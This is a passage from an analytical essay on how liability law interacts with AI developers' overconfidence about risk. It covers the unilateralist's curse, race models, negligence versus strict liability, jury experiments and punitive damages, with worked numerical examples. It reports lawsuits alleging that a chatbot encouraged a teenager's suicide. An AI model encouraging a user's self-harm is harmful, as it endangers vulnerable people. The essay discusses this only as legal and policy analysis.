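*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a related problem among people who want to do good. Each of them can take some action that affects everyone, and each acts if it seems beneficial on balance. If the action is harmful, the chance that at least one of them will misjudge it and go ahead rises with the number of people who could take it. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people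 could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse have the same structure, but a bidder seeks its own gain and loses its own money when it overpays, while a unilateralist acts for the common good and its mistakes can harm everyone. An AI developer that isn't liable for harm resembles the unilateralist in its effect on others, even if it only wants to make money. Strict liability makes the developer pay for its own mistakes, as an overpaying bidder does, which gives it a selfish reason to check whether it has underestimated the risk.

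Sophisticated bidders protect themselves by bidding less than their own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a unilateralist should likewise ask what the action is probably worth if everyone else judges it more harshly. In the example, the lowest of five estimates is on average $35 million below the true harm, so a developer could add $35 million to its own estimate before deciding. A developer that makes no such adjustment is overconfident, even if it has read its test results correctly, because it has ignored the chance that they are unusually favourable.

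The developers could also share their estimates or take a vote, which Bostrom and colleagues discuss as well. These methods all greatly reduce the chance of a harmful release, at little cost in lost benefits if one release is enough to provide them:

| How the five developers decide | Chance of at least one release if it earns $70m | Chance of at least one release if it earns $130m |
|---|---|---|
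| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | Nearly 100% |
| Each adds $35m to its estimate | 7% | 94% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They act on the average estimate | 1% | 99% |

Sharing estimates works well because independent errors tend to cancel when averaged. A single regulator deciding for everyone would also remove the selection effect, but its errors would apply to every developer.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies both curses to frontier AI. He argues that the competitor willing to build the most powerful AI agents the fastest is probably also the one that most underestimates the risks. Companies can learn from frequent accidents how accurate their risk estimates are, but catastrophes are too rare to teach them much. To illustrate the unilateralist's curse, he imagines an idealistic founder who wrongly believes they have made a superhuman AI safe,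 dismisses the few outsiders who can see the work, and releases the AI. A catastrophic mistake becomes more likely as the number of such founders grows.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks, and he favours compulsory insurance for catastrophic ones. He bases his argument that the fastest company is the most overconfident on auction theory and the industry's youth, not on a comparison of developers' risk estimates. Speed also depends on money, talent and willingness to take risks, so it is weaker evidence of a low risk estimate than a winning bid is of a high estimate of an item's value. His point about the number of developers is stronger because it requires only that their errors are independent and that any one of them can take a harmful action.

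### Is it always bad when optimists go first?

Society often benefits from people who ignore the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support a general rule against acting alone. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them presumably thought that was wrong. A forum post titled *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that people already face strong pressure to conform and that opponents of an action should point to specific harms. One reader replied that the curse assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good, which may not be true of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret.

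The case for optimistic entrepreneurs is similar. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, observes that a market economy depends on innovators who pursue projects that most people think are worthless. Most of these innovators are wrong, but society gains from having them try. He also argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually send it on to the next stage of development, because many later stages exist to detect dangers.

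An optimist does little damage if someone else can catch the mistake before it hurts anyone. Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious for small risks of extreme harm, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories. Liability can't replace checks by others, because it applies only after the harm and its deterrent effect depends on the optimist's own estimate of the risk.

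### Does a willingness to pay show that a model is safe?

Supporters of strict liability can reply that the rule makes developers back their safety claims with money. A developer that calls its model safe should be willing to pay if the model causes harm, and one that isn't willing to pay shouldn't release it.

Liability works well against dishonest developers that can afford to pay. Suppose a developer privately expects its model to cause $100 million of harm but tells the public to expect $20 million. Despite the false claim, the developer still expects to pay $100 million in damages, so it won't release the model if it would earn only $70 million.

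Liability therefore selects solvent developers that believe their models are safe. Whether those models are safe depends on how well informed that belief is. The five developers in the example had equally dangerous models, so all the variation in their estimates was error. In reality, a developer may have a low estimate because its model is safer than the others. In the next table, the estimates have the same spread, but some of their variance is assumed to reflect real differences in safety.

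| Share of variation due to real differences | Average true harm of released models | Average gain or loss to society per release |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100m | −$30m |
| Half | $77m | −$7m |
| Two-thirds | $70m | About zero |
| Four-fifths | $63m | +$7m |
| All | $54m | +$16m |

When real differences in safety account for at least about two-thirds of the variation in developers' estimates of their own safety, the average release is worth making. Below that share, the models released under liability are still safer than the industry average, but developers release too many of them.

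A developer that knew how reliable its estimates were could correct for this. If only half the variation in estimates reflected real differences, it would adjust an estimate of $54 million halfway towards the industry average, to $77 million, and decide not to release. It would release only if its first estimate was below $40 million, which would happen about 2% of the time. The selection problem comes from developers that don't make this correction.

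How well this screening works also depends on the type of harm. A developer with millions of users can measure how often its model gives bad medical advice, and differences between developers' estimates may mostly reflect real differences between models. Developers have little data on catastrophes that have never happened. Armstrong notes that estimates of such risks depend heavily on the theoretical model behind them, so different people reach very different conclusions. In the example, a wide spread of poorly informed estimates makes a harmful release likely.

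### What can developers learn from each other?

Developers use similar methods, read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their estimates are not fully independent. If all five developers in the example always made the same error, the chance that at least one of them would release would fall from 58% to 16%. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, it would be about 41%.

Shared errors don't reduce the average number of releases, though, which remains 0.8 because each developer still has a 16% chance of releasing. When errors are identical, all five developers release or none does. This lowers the expected harm if one release is enough to do all the damage, as when a developer publishes a model that anyone can copy. If each release causes separate harm, the expected harm is still $79 million.

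The problem is worse if developers also tend to estimate too low. If the five estimates were again independent but centred on $80 million instead of $100 million, the chance of at least one release would rise to 90%. Whether AI developers have such a bias is an empirical question, and the selection argument doesn't depend on it.

A developer might also learn from its rivals' restraint. Suppose it estimates the harm at $54 million but sees that four equally well-informed rivals, who would also earn $70 million, have decided not to release their products. The level of harm that best fits all five judgements is about $95 million, so the developer should hold back too. But restraint is hard to interpret, because a rival may have found a danger, its product may not be ready, or it may be waiting for someone else to test the market.

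In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two firms face this last possibility. Each can release its model immediately, or test it privately and decide in a second period whether to release it. If a firm releases an unsafe model, the model causes a catastrophe, and the firm pays damages and withdraws it. The two models may share the same flaws, so each firm can learn from the other's release. But a firm that releases a safe model first keeps more than half the market if its rival releases one later.

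The advantage of going first can start a race even when neither firm is overconfident. Suppose that safe models earn $100 million in each period, which the firms share, and that an unsafe model causes $950 million in damages. There is a 10% chance that both models are unsafe, and otherwise both are safe. A firm that releases alone in the first period expects to earn $90 million and pay $95 million, a loss of $5 million. If private testing would reveal any flaw, waiting would maximize the firms' combined expected profit.

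However, a firm that releases first keeps 60% of the market in the second period instead of 50%. This is worth $10 million if the models are safe, or $9 million on average, which exceeds the $5 million loss. Each firm therefore releases at once whatever its rival does, even though both know the true risk, so an early release is not by itself evidence of overconfidence.

Higher damages can stop this race. If damages were above $1.08 billion, both firms would wait. Between $990 million and $1.08 billion, each firm would release only if it expected the other to release. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out".

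The firms may also have the opposite problem. Suppose that damages are again $950 million, but testing detects only 70% of unsafe models and the chance that both models are unsafe is 12%. Each firm's expected profit over the two periods is then:

| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases now | $31m | $27m |
| Firm waits | $35m | $15m |

A firm prefers to release if its rival waits, and to wait if its rival releases. One firm therefore releases and the other learns from its experience. In other cases both firms hold back and neither learns anything, although they would have done better together by releasing. Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry".

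Both firms have the same risk estimate in this model, so it doesn't explain which of them releases first. A small difference in their estimates could determine the order. If one firm put the risk at 10% instead of the true 12%, it would want to release regardless of what its rival did, and a calibrated rival would prefer to wait and let it take the risk. At the true risk, the calibrated firm's expected profit would be $35 million and the optimistic firm's would be $27 million.

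Waiting for a rival's experiment makes sense for the firm, but the public may bear much of the harm, because damages may not cover all of it. The benefit to society also depends on being able to withdraw an unsafe model. If the first firm has published its model for anyone to download, its rival may learn that the model is dangerous only after nobody can withdraw it.

Choi and colleagues conclude that setting damages at a suitable level would solve only part of the problem. They would also reduce the advantage of going first and the similarity between models, but they doubt that governments have good ways to do either. They think direct regulation may be justified where competition still leads to premature releases.

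### Can the least cautious developer set the standard?

Competition may also make careful developers behave more like careless ones. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, considers rivals developing a technology that could destroy all of them. Each chooses how tightly to restrict its own version. Looser restrictions improve a developer's chance of winning the market, but the risk of catastrophe depends on the loosest restrictions anyone chooses.

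A developer with tighter restrictions than its loosest rival puts itself at a disadvantage without making anyone safer, so it loosens them to match that rival's. In any stable outcome in which developers don't choose at random, they all have the same restrictions, and how tight these can be depends only on the most reckless developer. If a small technical advantage is very likely to decide who wins, all developers may abandon restrictions, even if they value winning far less than they fear a catastrophe.

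Polborn uses "most reckless" to mean the developer that most values winning relative to avoiding catastrophe. All developers in the model agree about the risk. But when the risk is small, halving a developer's estimate of it affects the developer's choice in nearly the same way as doubling the value it places on winning. An unusually overconfident developer could therefore lower the standard for all developers, including those that estimate the risk accurately.

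Recklessness is worst with two developers and eases as more compete, because slightly loosening restrictions then does less to improve any one developer's chance of winning. Under the unilateralist's curse, however, each additional developer makes a harmful release more likely. Reducing the number of frontier developers could therefore make a mistaken release less likely but the race among those remaining more reckless.

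Polborn's result depends on a catastrophe that harms every developer equally, whoever causes it. In smaller accidents, a developer pays only for the harm its own model causes, so liability gives a careful developer a reason not to copy its rivals. Under strict liability, the monitoring system in the running example still pays for itself, whatever the developer's rivals do.

A negligence rule may offer less protection because courts look to industry standards. If competition leads most developers to drop a precaution, a court may be less likely to find that a reasonable developer would have kept it.

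### Do damages eventually remove overconfident developers?

Liability could correct its bias towards overconfident developers if they went out of business or learned from their mistakes. This could take a very long time if accidents are rare.

The overconfident developer with t = 0.5 saves $600 million over ten years by not buying the monitoring system. This is a bad decision, because monitoring would have prevented $800 million of expected harm over those years. But the developer has a 90% chance of getting through them without an accident, in which case it will have more money than a careful rival to spend on computing power, staff or lower prices. It would take about 69 years for half of such developers to have had an accident.

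Frequent harms correct mistakes much faster. Each row of the next table describes a developer that causes $100 million of expected harm a year.

| Size of each accident | How often it happens | Chance of none in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1% chance a year | 90% |
| $1 billion | 10% chance a year | 35% |
| $200 million | 50% chance a year | 0.1% |
| $100,000 | 1,000 a year | Practically zero |

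Suppose a developer expects 500 of the smallest accidents a year, but the true rate is about 1,000. If victims bring their claims promptly, the developer will notice its mistake within weeks, because after one month it will have had about 83 accidents instead of the expected 42 or so. It can then update its estimate without going bankrupt. Liability is therefore much better at correcting overconfidence about everyday malfunctions than about catastrophes.

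Economists have long debated whether markets reward accurate beliefs. Milton Friedman argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that competition tends to eliminate firms that don't behave as if they were maximizing their returns. Alvaro Sandroni formalized this idea in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), which showed that, among equally patient investors, those who predict accurately eventually hold all the wealth.

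The result depends on what investors can trade. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Lawrence Blume and David Easley found that selection for accurate beliefs can fail when markets are incomplete, meaning that people can't buy and sell protection against every possible event. Similarly, a calibrated AI developer that thinks its rival will cause a catastrophe has no easy way to bet on it. The developer loses customers now and gains from being right only if the catastrophe happens.

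Some models go further and show how overconfidence can be profitable. J. Bradford De Long and colleagues, in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991), examined traders who underestimate how much returns vary. These traders buy more risky assets than they should, but such assets return more on average, so the traders can end up with most of the wealth. A developer that skips the monitoring system, however, loses $20 million a year on average. It can still prosper for decades, but through luck rather than a higher average return.

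Overconfidence can also deter rivals. Albert Kyle and F. Albert Wang, in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree* (1997), showed that an overconfident trader can earn more than a rational opponent, because the opponent knows the overconfident trader will trade aggressively and so trades less. A developer with a reputation for releasing early might gain in the same way if its rivals gave up on a market they expected it to dominate. It would gain less if they waited, as in the two-firm example, and entered once they had seen whether its model was safe.

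An accident may also hurt the careful firms. Trout cites nuclear power, where the 1979 Three Mile Island accident damaged the whole American industry and the 2011 Fukushima accident led Japan to shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. An AI catastrophe could similarly turn the public against every developer, including those that had invested in safety and held back dangerous models.

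This shared danger can also give firms a reason to police each other. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and presses managers to improve them. Trout considers it unusually effective self-regulation and attributes part of its success to federal regulators' power to revoke licences. He thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, could be the start of something similar but has a very long way to go. Competition law and distrust between rivals are both obstacles.

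## How do courts treat a developer's sincere but mistaken belief that its model is safe?

A developer that sincerely believed its model was safe must still compensate the victims if a reasonable developer would have recognized the danger. Its actual belief matters mainly when a court decides whether to award punitive damages as well. As a result, a developer that studied a risk and went ahead may fare worse than one that never investigated it.

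### What a reasonable developer would have known

Courts judge negligence by an objective standard. In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a farmer stacked his hay near a neighbour's cottages in a way that made it likely to catch fire. People warned him, he said he would chance it, and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his best judgement, but the court refused to let the standard of care vary with each person's judgement. Under California's model jury instructions, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors similarly decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

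Courts apply the same idea to companies through "constructive knowledge", treating a company as if it knew what it should have found out. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug with actual or constructive knowledge that it is too harmful for anyone to use.

Under strict liability, the developer's belief is irrelevant to compensation. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive does give manufacturers a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but a manufacturer's own ignorance is not enough.

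Lawyers disagree about whether negligence law can deal with dangers that nobody could have predicted. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that it can't, because a court could not name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent if too much risk remains, as selling a drug can be. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, a defence he thinks would invite punitive damages. The developers all said that they had taken reasonable precautions.

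But the court applies its objective standard after the accident, and the developer must choose its precautions before it. In the running example, a developer with t = 0.5 goes without monitoring even under a negligence rule. It may know that no court would excuse its optimism, but it underestimates its chance of ending up in court by half. If the accident happens, the victims have a good claim for $10 billion, but the law has failed to prevent the accident.

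The objective standard might influence an overconfident developer through its lawyers. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence, a company's general counsel can tell its leaders that following best practice will give them some protection in court. Under strict liability, counsel can't make that argument, and more of the decision falls to businesspeople and programmers, who may be less sensitive to the risk. This is a plausible advantage of negligence, though lawyers will have little influence if leaders think a lawsuit is very unlikely.

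### When actual knowledge matters

Punitive damages depend on the defendant's state of mind. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, allows them for outrageous conduct that shows an evil motive or reckless indifference to others' rights. Ramakrishnan notes that the modern standard includes consciously disregarding a known and substantial risk. A sincere belief that the risk is small is therefore a much better defence against punitive damages than against compensatory ones.

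Some duties to warn also depend on what the defendant already knows. Another rule in the *Restatement* requires the supplier of a dangerous object to warn users if it knows, or has reason to know, of the danger. A supplier has reason to know if the information it already holds points to the danger. This standard does not require it to look for more. Manufacturers generally face the stricter test of what they should have known, so the difference may matter more to a company that passes on someone else's model than to the company that trained it.

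Suppose three developers each skip the monitoring system and each cause a $10 billion accident. The first estimated the yearly risk at 1% and went ahead anyway. The second tested its model honestly and concluded that the risk was 0.5%. The third never made an estimate. If monitoring was part of due care, all three owe the victims compensation, but only the first clearly disregarded a risk it knew about. The third developer's files contain the least evidence against it, even though it made the least effort on safety. But a court may treat it as reckless if the victims can show that it avoided testing because it feared the results.

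### Do juries punish companies for studying risk?

W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, tested how jurors react to companies that weigh the cost of safety against lives. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes his first experiment, in which 489 people eligible for jury service considered a case about a car's electrical system. A safer design would have prevented ten expected deaths and cost $40 million, which is $400 per car or $4 million per life saved. The victims' families had already received $800,000 in compensatory damages, and the company had since fixed the design. After reading standard instructions on punitive damages, each person decided whether to award any, and how much.

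Different groups read different accounts of how the company had made its decision. A second experiment with 206 people added two more versions.

| What the company did | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| Made no analysis and thought any risk was not significant | 85% | $1m |
| Made an analysis that valued a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5m |
| Made an analysis that valued a life at $3m, as the road safety regulator then did | No lower | $10m |
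| Ignored an analysis by a staff engineer | 89% | $3m |
| Made an analysis and explained how similar ones had improved safety | 76% | $1m |

The company in the first row resembles an overconfident developer. It sincerely thought the risk was insignificant, but 85% of the mock jurors still wanted to punish it. They seem to have been much more willing to award punitive damages than the legal standard allows, although the company admitted thinking there might be some risk.

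Companies that analysed the risk mostly did worse than those that didn't. Even when a company used the regulator's own value for a life, the median award was ten times as high as with no analysis. Viscusi suggests the jurors treated the company's figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it.

The abstract of Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) states that such analyses made punitive awards more frequent, but his 2015 account of the same experiment reports larger awards and no change in frequency. The evidence is therefore better for the effect on the size of awards.

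In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, Robert MacCoun accepted the basic result but argued that the jurors may have been rejecting the idea that a company can trade lives against money, rather than making a mistake. He also warned that such an experiment can show that a bias exists but cannot measure its size in real trials, where lawyers argue both sides and jurors deliberate together.

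Every company in the experiments decided against the safer design, so the results also don't show that studying a danger hurts a company that then fixes it.

Real verdicts are hard to interpret too. In 1973 Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors, calculated that preventing fatal fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car, valuing a life at $200,000. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against the company after a fire badly burned six people in one of its cars. The plaintiffs said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. The trial judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion. Viscusi thinks the jurors objected to the calculation itself, but he also shows that it set the value of a life too low. At $7 million per life, in line with research at the time of the trial, the safer tank was worth about $77 per car. The jury may instead have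 been punishing the company for the low value it put on a life.

Viscusi believes that verdicts like this one led American carmakers to stop doing risk analyses. He points to the 315-page report that General Motors commissioned on a faulty ignition switch, which the company had by then linked to 13 deaths. The report mentions no safety studies of the switch. This fits his theory but doesn't establish it, because a company with poor safety management might not have done such studies anyway.

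### The incentive not to investigate

Even a free study can make a developer worse off if a jury may punish the developer for having known the result. Without that risk, a free study should never make the developer worse off, because it can always ignore a study it doesn't like.

Suppose again that due care clearly includes monitoring. The developer that puts the yearly risk at 0.5% expects to pay $50 million a year in damages if it goes without. Now suppose that its 0.5% averages a 20% chance that the risk is 1% and an 80% chance that it is 0.375%, and that a free, accurate study would settle the question. If the study showed 1%, the developer would install monitoring for $60 million. If it showed 0.375%, the developer would go without and expect to pay $37.5 million. The developer would want to do the study because it would reduce its expected cost from $50 million to $42 million. Since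 the true risk is 1%, it would then install monitoring.

Suppose instead that a jury would double the damages if the developer had studied the risk and still gone without monitoring. Even after a reassuring result, the developer would then expect to pay $75 million without monitoring, so it would spend the $60 million on monitoring whatever the study showed. If it does neither the study nor the monitoring, it expects to pay only $50 million, so it does neither. Any increase in damages above about 27% would also lead it to avoid the study.

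A central part of Ramakrishnan's case against relying on liability alone is that it can discourage developers from testing their models. Test results can help victims prove that a model caused their injury and that the developer knew of the danger. Makers of toxic chemicals have the same incentive not to test, but regulators can order them to do it. He thinks AI developers face much less pressure of that kind, although some recent statutes require them to report on safety. Society also depends unusually heavily on AI developers to discover the risks, because most of the expertise is inside those companies.

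The temptation to avoid testing is strongest for a developer that already suspects something is wrong. A very overconfident developer expects good results, so it fears testing less but also sees less reason to pay for it.

#### Would strict liability be better?

Despite this problem, Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability. Plaintiffs could still seek punitive damages under strict liability, so records of what a developer knew could still be used against it. Evidence that a model caused an injury would be even more damaging, because the developer would have to pay whether or not it had been careful.

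He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model for anyone to download. If criminals use a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to show which model was used. If the criminals had instead used the model through the developer's own service, the developer's logs might have identified them. Both liability rules therefore give the developer a reason to publish the model, even though that is the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, however, a jury may hold that choice against the developer.

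Negligence suits also reveal more information, because plaintiffs have to investigate how the company made its decisions. Ramakrishnan thinks the resulting damage to a company's reputation may deter it more than the money it has to pay.

His argument is stronger for disclosing risks than for investigating them. Under strict liability, a developer that finds and fixes a flaw reduces its own future damages, even if no outsider learns of the test. It gains little under negligence from extra testing that a court can't observe. Strict liability may therefore encourage developers to search more for flaws in private, while negligence gives them a better reason to show others what they found.

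#### Can failure to test be negligent?

One reply to Ramakrishnan is that a developer can't protect itself from liability by not testing its model, because a reasonable developer would have tested it. He accepts that a company can use its diligence as evidence of reasonable care. Published standards strengthen the reply. If most developers test whether their models can help make biological weapons, a developer that skips the test will find it hard to argue that it acted reasonably.

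But the victims must also prove that the test the developer failed to run would have prevented their injury. Since nobody ran it, nobody knows for certain what it would have found, or whether the developer would have changed its plans. Weil thinks this will defeat many claims. Ramakrishnan is more optimistic, because courts have relaxed the burden of proof in similar situations. For example, when a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, courts often let the jury presume that the victim would have followed a warning.

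Published standards help courts least when a danger is new. A court can ask whether a developer ran a standard test for a well-known risk, but it can't easily fault the developer for omitting a test that nobody has invented. Victims may also struggle to find experts to testify about what the developer should have done. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of the large developers founded many of the leading independent testing organisations, which depend on those developers for access to models.

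He suggests making it easier to prove negligence when a model behaves in a plainly unacceptable way, such as encouraging a user's suicide. The plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Developers would then gain less from having no records, though their files would still matter for punitive damages.

Legislatures could go further by penalizing ignorance. Ramakrishnan proposes extra damages against a developer that failed to look for and disclose the harm it caused, or that did not employ independent investigators. Directors might have to pay personally after a catastrophe if the company had not employed independent investigators. He also considers penalizing a developer for omitting a safeguard that a comparable developer used, if it might have prevented the catastrophe.

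These penalties would correct the bias against testing, because a developer that tested would fare better in court than one that did not. But they apply only after a harmful accident, so a developer that expects no accident will give them little weight. Ramakrishnan himself doubts that they would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for relying on tort law and thought detailed regulation might be premature. He now thinks regulation is urgent because highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

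### What plaintiffs say the developers knew

Plaintiffs in the chatbot lawsuits use a company's internal warnings as evidence. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google over the death of her teenage son. The founders of Character Technologies had worked on similar chatbots at Google, and Garcia alleged that Google's own research had warned of the dangers. The judge allowed her to pursue a claim that Google had aided and abetted the wrongdoing, which would have required her to prove actual knowledge. The case settled in January 2026, along with four related cases, according to Ramakrishnan, so no jury will decide what either company knew.

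In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him, makes more detailed claims about the release of the GPT-4o model. It alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch forward to beat Google by a day, that the company then squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

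In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI says that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model passed. If a jury believed OpenAI but found the tests inadequate, the company could still owe compensation for negligence. The estate would have a harder time getting punitive damages, which would require evidence that OpenAI knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. The safety staff's alleged objections are important because they could provide that evidence.

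The *Raine* allegations also support the argument that failing to look for risks is not a safe defence, since the estate treats the shortened testing as a fault in itself. But a company with no safety staff would have had nobody to object. Ramakrishnan's article, which cites material from as late as July 2026, reports no settlement or judgment in *Raine*. Other plaintiffs have copied the allegations, and one also alleges that Microsoft approved the release knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

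### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that has not happened

Weil proposes using punitive damages to deter what he calls uninsurable risks, catastrophes too large for any developer to pay for. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* sets out the idea, and Filan (2024) interviews Weil about the paper in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would exceed both the company's assets and any plausible insurance policy, so even the largest developer would be judgment-proof.

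A court can't collect damages after such a catastrophe, so Weil would have it collect them earlier. When a model causes a smaller accident that the developer can pay for, the court would add punitive damages for the related catastrophe the developer risked.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million a year. Assume for simplicity that the developer would never pay any of it. Suppose the same weakness also has a 10% chance each year of causing a near miss that costs $100 million. If the court awards $1 billion in punitive damages for each near miss, the developer's expected punitive damages are $100 million a year, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe.

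Under this proposal, the court must estimate the chance of the catastrophe, with help from experts. In a follow-up post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil asks technical researchers to lay the groundwork for the calculation. Jurors may handle these estimates badly. In a separate set of experiments, reported in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that mock jurors made especially large errors when a loss was improbable but very large. A sample of state judges did better.

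The proposal has an advantage when a developer is overconfident about catastrophes. Because the court's estimate determines the award, even a developer that thinks a catastrophe is impossible has a reason to prevent near misses. The developer may also judge the frequency of near misses more accurately than that of catastrophes, because near misses are more common.

But the developer still has to foresee the award. Weil's follow-up post describes the goal as making developers expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause, and a developer that expects to cause no harm will expect to pay nothing. If the developer in the example thinks near misses are half as likely as they really are, it expects to pay $50 million a year instead of $100 million. If it also thinks the catastrophe is half as likely as it really is, and assumes a court will agree, it expects an award of $500 million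 and a yearly cost of $25 million. Weil favours legislation partly because a statute would give developers advance notice of such awards, which courts can't announce before the first case.

The proposal also depends on near misses being reasonably common. If they happened once in a thousand years instead of once in ten, the court would have to award $100 billion each time, which few developers could pay. Weil acknowledges this limit, writing for the Institute for Law & AI that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots first. A developer might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil would therefore base the award on how much precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

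Weil's proposal would require considerable changes to American law. Punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, so most sincerely mistaken developers would not owe them. Weil wants to drop that requirement. The Constitution may also be an obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be lawful, and the $1 billion award in the example is exactly ten times. However, the Court had upheld a much higher ratio in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. Weil was still advancing the proposal in February 2026, in a talk at Harvard College (2026) that combined it with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

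## Do AI developers in fact overrate the safety of their models?

The evidence that founders and managers in general overrate their own prospects is fairly strong, but the evidence about AI developers is thinner. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that safeguards they relied on had failed, and both admitted they had missed something. But neither has published a risk estimate precise enough for anyone to work out the company's belief factor.

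### What would show it?

The clearest evidence would be a developer's recorded forecast of the probability that its model will cause a certain kind of harm within a certain time. Researchers could compare that forecast with how often the harm happened, or with an estimate from independent experts who had seen the same information.

Comparing developers' risk estimates with outcomes takes a very long time when the harm is rare. To tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 0.5%, researchers would need roughly 1,000 developer-years, in which they would expect ten accidents at the higher risk and five at the lower. They therefore have to rely mostly on independent estimates and on smaller, more frequent failures.

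A bad outcome isn't enough by itself, because the estimate may have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time.

### New businesses and the Space Shuttle

*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) surveyed 2,994 people who had recently become business owners. Of these, 81% put their odds of success at seven in ten or better, and a third put them at ten in ten. The owners gave lower odds to other businesses like their own. Poorly prepared owners were about as optimistic as well-prepared ones.

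These odds were stated near the start, as the test requires, but the outcomes have to come from other data. One study of American manufacturing found that about 62% of new entrants had left their industry within five years. Some of them may have sold at a profit, and people who have just put their savings into a business have reason to sound optimistic. Still, a third of new owners can't all have been right to feel certain.

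Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested the same tendency in the laboratory for *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). In each round, 12 to 16 people separately decided whether to enter a market with room for two to eight winners. The winners shared $50 and every other entrant lost $10, so the group lost money overall if more than five entrants failed to win. The entrants' ranking depended on chance in some rounds and on their performance in a quiz or puzzle in others.

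More people entered when the ranking depended on skill. Since the same people faced the same prizes in both kinds of round, a taste for gambling can't explain the difference. The effect was larger among people who had volunteered after hearing that skill at trivia would pay, and those groups typically lost money in the skill rounds. These volunteers seem to have forgotten that their rivals had also volunteered because they were good at trivia. An AI developer could make a similar mistake if it took pride in its excellent safety researchers and forgot that its rivals had excellent ones too.

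Neither study is about physical danger. The best-known evidence on that comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), he found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. About 1 in 25 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, and Feynman doubted that even 1 in 1,000 was attainable with the technology of the time.

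The Shuttle flew 135 times and NASA lost two of them, so this case comes unusually close to the ideal test:

| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Chance of at least one loss in the first 25 flights | Belief factor, judged by the full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% | 0.0007 |
| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 22% | 0.7 |
| Full record | 2 in 135 | 31% | 1 |

The space shuttle Challenger was lost on the program's 25th flight. A court that wanted to correct for the NASA managers' overconfidence by raising damages would have to award about 1,500 times the loss.

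Feynman was not sure the managers believed their figure. He thought they might have used it to reassure the government and keep their funding. If they did believe it, he wrote, they had communicated astonishingly badly with their engineers.

Trout applies the general argument to AI, listing overconfidence among the distortions in a young industry with many venture-backed startups. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but several AI founders talk openly about disaster, which is an important difference from the owners in the 1988 survey.

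### Published risk ratings and outside reviews

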